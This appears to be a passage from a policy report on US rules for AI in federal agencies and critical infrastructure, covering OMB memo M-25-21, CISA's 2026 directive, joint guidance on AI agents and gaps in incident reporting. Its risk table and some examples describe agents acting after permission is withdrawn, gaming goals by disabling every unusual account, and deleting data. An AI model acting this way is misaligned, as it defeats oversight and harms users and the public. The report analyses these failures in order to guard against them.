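The main rule for agencies' use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. The memo gives agencies extra duties when they use high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. These include effects on critical infrastructure, public safety and access to critical government services.

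OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services, traffic control, and industrial equipment whose movements could seriously injure people. An agency can depart from the presumption if an official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, but it must also publish a summary of the decision.

The FAA's planning tool SMART is a doubtful case. OMB's list includes traffic control, but if planners treat SMART's output as one forecast among several, the FAA could argue that it is not a principal basis for any decision. The Weather Service's translated warnings are also a doubtful case. OMB lists translation only when the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision, so a translated tornado warning would have to qualify because of its effect on safety.

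The memo also covers AI that a contractor uses on an agency's behalf, so it would have applied at El Dorado if L3Harris had sent an AI agent to configure the device. It does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so Google's quota system and Intrado's 911 counter would not be covered even if a federal agency ran them. If an AI agent that isolates devices meets the definition of high-impact AI, the agency has to assess it as such. The agency does not have to do this for a script with the same access rights, though general federal security rules still apply to the script.

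AI in national security systems is exempt, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact practices. A separate presidential memo from June 2026 pushes national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for their high-impact uses of AI, and they must safely stop using any AI that does not comply. Before deployment, an agency must test the AI and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI examines the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must then monitor the AI, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight, offer people a review of decisions that harm them, and collect feedback.

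Some of these rules would help with failures like those in earlier sections. Monitoring must be able to detect changes in data or in how staff use the AI, which could reveal that a model has drifted. OMB also counts it as a risk when AI "silently declines to take an action", much as FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped raising alarms in 2003.

M-25-21 leaves most of the engineering to each agency. It does not require caps, protected lists, staged rollouts or rehearsed fallbacks, and it requires a fail-safe only "when practicable". An agency could complete all seven of the memo's practices and still run an AI agent that isolates 2,000 devices a minute. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

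OMB recognises that some safety mechanisms, such as earthquake warnings, have to act before anyone could approve the action, so it lets agencies choose a different form of oversight for them.

### When a person's review changes the category

An AI use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, applied this principle to hiring in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not treat AI output as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and reasoning. If officials merely approve the output, the use is high-impact.

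OPM wrote this test for hiring, but it would also make sense for an AI security agent. Suppose an analyst examines the evidence for each isolation request in the morning but approves requests in bulk by late afternoon. The agent's output has then become the principal basis for the decisions, although the written procedure has not changed. Such a change is quite likely, since testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. An agency that classifies its AI from the written procedure alone could easily choose the wrong category.

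### Waivers, pilots and the agencies' record

A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency responding to a hurricane could plausibly cite the second reason. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which can conflict with the job of deciding on waivers.

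Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The memo does not define limited scale. Trials on 500 office laptops and 500 dispatch consoles might both qualify, but the consequences would be very different if the agent failed.

The exemption could matter a great deal because most of the about 3,600 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025 were still in pilots or earlier stages, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Part of the 70% increase came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects. Without NASA, the increase would have been roughly 50%.

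Agencies also differed widely in how many uses they reported as high-impact. Some of this variation reflects their work, since an emergency agency should have more such uses than a statistics office, but some may come from different readings of "principal basis". The number of high-impact uses is a poor measure of compliance because it does not show how well an agency tested them.

Later memos have changed the rules around M-25-21 but do not appear to have replaced it, and OPM was still applying it in August 2026. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to obtain documents from AI suppliers on training, risk reduction and test scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Scores for accuracy and bias would not measure how often a product isolates the wrong device, so an agency would have to ask for that figure separately.

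In January 2026 OMB withdrew two memos that had required agencies to obtain security assurances from software suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB has also replaced the 2021 rules on agencies' security logs, CyberScoop reported. Investigators would need such logs to work out what an AI agent did.

### The June 2026 order and CISA's directive

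President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is mainly about defending computer systems and giving the government early access to powerful models. It does not limit what an agency's own AI agents may do, and it mentions AI agents only where it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use them to break into computers.

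The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' systems. CISA also had to help states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Few of these organisations can afford a large security team, so they have much to gain from the tools, but they may also have nobody on duty at night to notice that a tool has disconnected the wrong machines.

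Eight days later, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk security flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time available to fix them.

Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and were given 180 days to prepare, ExecutiveGov reported. The preparation period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires compliance with its own matching rules by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026).

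The directive does not cover AI agents, but it affects how fast agencies change their systems. Three days is enough for a short staged rollout, with 1% of machines on the first day, 10% on the second and the rest on the third. That would expose a patch that crashes machines immediately, but not one that fails after a week. Deferring minor repairs should reduce the number of changes, so the directive could raise or lower the number of outages.

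### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate, the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, and one cybersecurity agency each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the most detailed official advice on AI agents in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is needed at all.

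The guidance sorts risks into five classes. The table applies them to one proposed use, an agent that disables accounts when it detects signs of a stolen password.

| Risk class | How the agent could fail | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Its access rights also let it delete accounts or rewrite policies | Grant only the rights the task needs |
| Design and configuration | It checks its permission once at start-up and keeps acting after staff withdraw it | Check permission at every request |
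| Behaviour | It reduces thefts by disabling every account that looks unusual | Set explicit prohibitions and test for such shortcuts |
| Structural | It trusts a false report from another agent and disables hundreds of accounts | Isolate agents and validate what they send one another |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent's decision caused a lockout | Keep full logs that the agent cannot alter |

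Whether disabling an account is a low-risk task depends on whose account it is. The agencies recommend rating each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not set thresholds. The rule for acting on an alarm can set one. The threshold is the harm of a wrong action divided by the combined harm of a wrong action and a missed threat, and the agent should act if the chance that the alert is real is higher. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, and missing a real theft would lose 200 hours of work. If wrongly disabling an office worker's account would lose one hour, the threshold is 1/201, or 0.5%, so the agent should act. If wrongly disabling a dispatcher's account would do as much harm as losing 100 hours, the threshold is 100/300, or 33%, so the agent should ask first.

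The agencies also want system designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. In this case the agency could require approval before the agent acts on any dispatcher's account or on a batch of more than five accounts. The agencies advise increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures, so the agency could begin with an agent that only recommends actions, then let it act on office accounts if its record is good.

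M-25-21 could also treat the same agent differently depending on whose account it disables. Disabling a dispatcher's account could affect emergency services, which OMB presumes to be high-impact. Disabling an ordinary office account fits none of the listed categories, so the agency would have to judge whether losing the account has a significant effect.

Some of the recommended controls create new dependencies. The agencies want agents to prove their identity before every privileged action and to check each request with a central service. If that service fails, the agents stop, as they would with short-lived credentials. Stopping an agent that disables accounts would help during a burst of false alerts but do harm during a real attack. The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's output, which helps less if the agents share a model.

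The advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks is sensible while error rates are unknown, but the agencies report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations that already use agents for riskier tasks will find the guidance's controls more useful than its warning. The guidance complements the agencies' December 2025 advice on AI near physical equipment, and both are voluntary.

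### What the sector risk assessments left out

To write binding rules for infrastructure, regulators would need some idea of which AI risks are most serious. GAO checked the 17 sector assessments from 2024 against six steps of a sound risk assessment and found that none completed all six. Fifteen fully explained their methods and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risks. But no agency fully matched those measures to particular risks, because none had worked out how serious each risk was.

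Ranking failures only by the harm each one causes can mislead. Suppose a mistaken pump shutdown wastes 10,000 hours of the public's time and happens once in 20 years, while a utility's chatbot gives 6,000 wrong answers a year that each waste ten minutes. On average, the shutdown wastes 500 hours a year and the chatbot wastes 1,000. The utility might still deal with the pump first, since a shutdown that large could cut off a hospital's water, but it needs to know both the harm per failure and the yearly average to make that choice.

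The Department of Homeland Security issued a better template in August 2024, though it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps, and CISA planned another update that November, in time for the next assessments in January 2025. Also in January, President Trump revoked the order that required the assessments every year. A 2021 law still requires lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but whether the detailed work on AI continues now depends much more on the department.

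The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs or uses AI. NIST also writes profiles that adapt the framework to a particular setting or technology, including one for generative AI published in 2024. A useful profile for critical infrastructure would have to cover how far the effects of a wrong command could spread and how long staff need to take manual control, which matter little for an office chatbot.

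### Who has to report an AI failure

M-25-21 requires agencies to report their AI uses, waivers and decisions on which uses are high-impact. It does not require them to report individual failures to OMB or the public. If an agency's monitoring showed that an AI agent had locked out 300 employees, the agency could correct the fault without telling anyone outside the agency.

Other laws cover some failures. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to report security incidents to CISA, and to report major ones to Congress within seven days. The act defines an incident as an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or security policy. If an AI agent misuses access that its own agency gave it, the event may not meet that definition.

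Once CISA's final rule is in effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require private operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The Act defines an incident in a similar way, so it probably would not cover a deletion like the one at Amazon, where the engineer's permissions allowed the agent to act. An intrusion like the one at Services Australia would fit the definition better, but the Act puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. Services Australia could not have reported the intrusion because it had not noticed it, and OpenAI, which knew about it, would have had no duty to report it under this law.

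Federal agencies do not need specific authority over AI to receive reports of serious outages it causes. Telephone companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, and electricity companies must report major disturbances to the Department of Energy, whatever the cause. However, officials would learn of the AI's part only if the company reported it.

A smaller failure might not trigger any of these reporting duties. In a hypothetical county 911 centre, an AI agent wrongly disables the accounts of all 20 dispatchers for an hour. The dispatchers work from paper maps, and an ambulance arrives late. Calls still arrive, so the telephone company has no outage to report. Duties that cover intrusions or federal agencies do not apply either, because no intruder was involved and the county is not a federal agency. Federal officials might not hear about the failure.

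### Whether rules should bind operators

The instruments differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Civilian federal agencies | Their contractors | Private operators and local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Binding | Covers AI they use for an agency | Does not apply |
| CISA directive 26-04 | Binding | Applies through contracts | Encouraged |
| Guidance on AI agents | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
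| NIST framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CISA has told agencies to review their contracts so that suppliers support the requirements of its directive, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA has only "strongly encouraged" infrastructure owners to follow the directive, AFCEA reported.

The case for going beyond voluntary advice is that operators do not pay for most of the harm. Suppose a utility saves $1 million a year by letting an agent act without approval, which adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major outage. The outage would cost the company $20 million and its customers $500 million. The added risk therefore costs the company an expected $200,000 a year, less than it saves, and costs its customers an expected $5 million. A penalty could remove the company's financial reason to take that risk, which voluntary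 advice leaves in place.

In 2005 Congress provided for the mandatory grid reliability rules that the task force on the 2003 blackout had wanted. OpenAI's Jason Kwon supported a narrower requirement, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, in evidence to Australia's parliament.

The White House generally takes the opposite view. The June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls the voluntary approach "a workable starting point". BGR also reports that President Trump rejected an earlier draft in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. It is unclear how much the order changed as a result, because BGR describes the final version as scaled back, while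 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical.

These objections are mostly about companies that build AI models. A government could require a power company to limit what its AI agents can do without requiring licenses for model releases, so opponents of licensing need not oppose rules for operators.

Other arguments against binding operators now are stronger. Regulators do not know how often agents fail in this work, so any cap they set would be partly a guess, and one set too low could slow the response to a real attack. A water utility with two technicians might also spend more time proving compliance than checking its agent. These problems apply much more to detailed technical rules than to a duty to report serious failures, and those reports would give regulators the error rates they lack.
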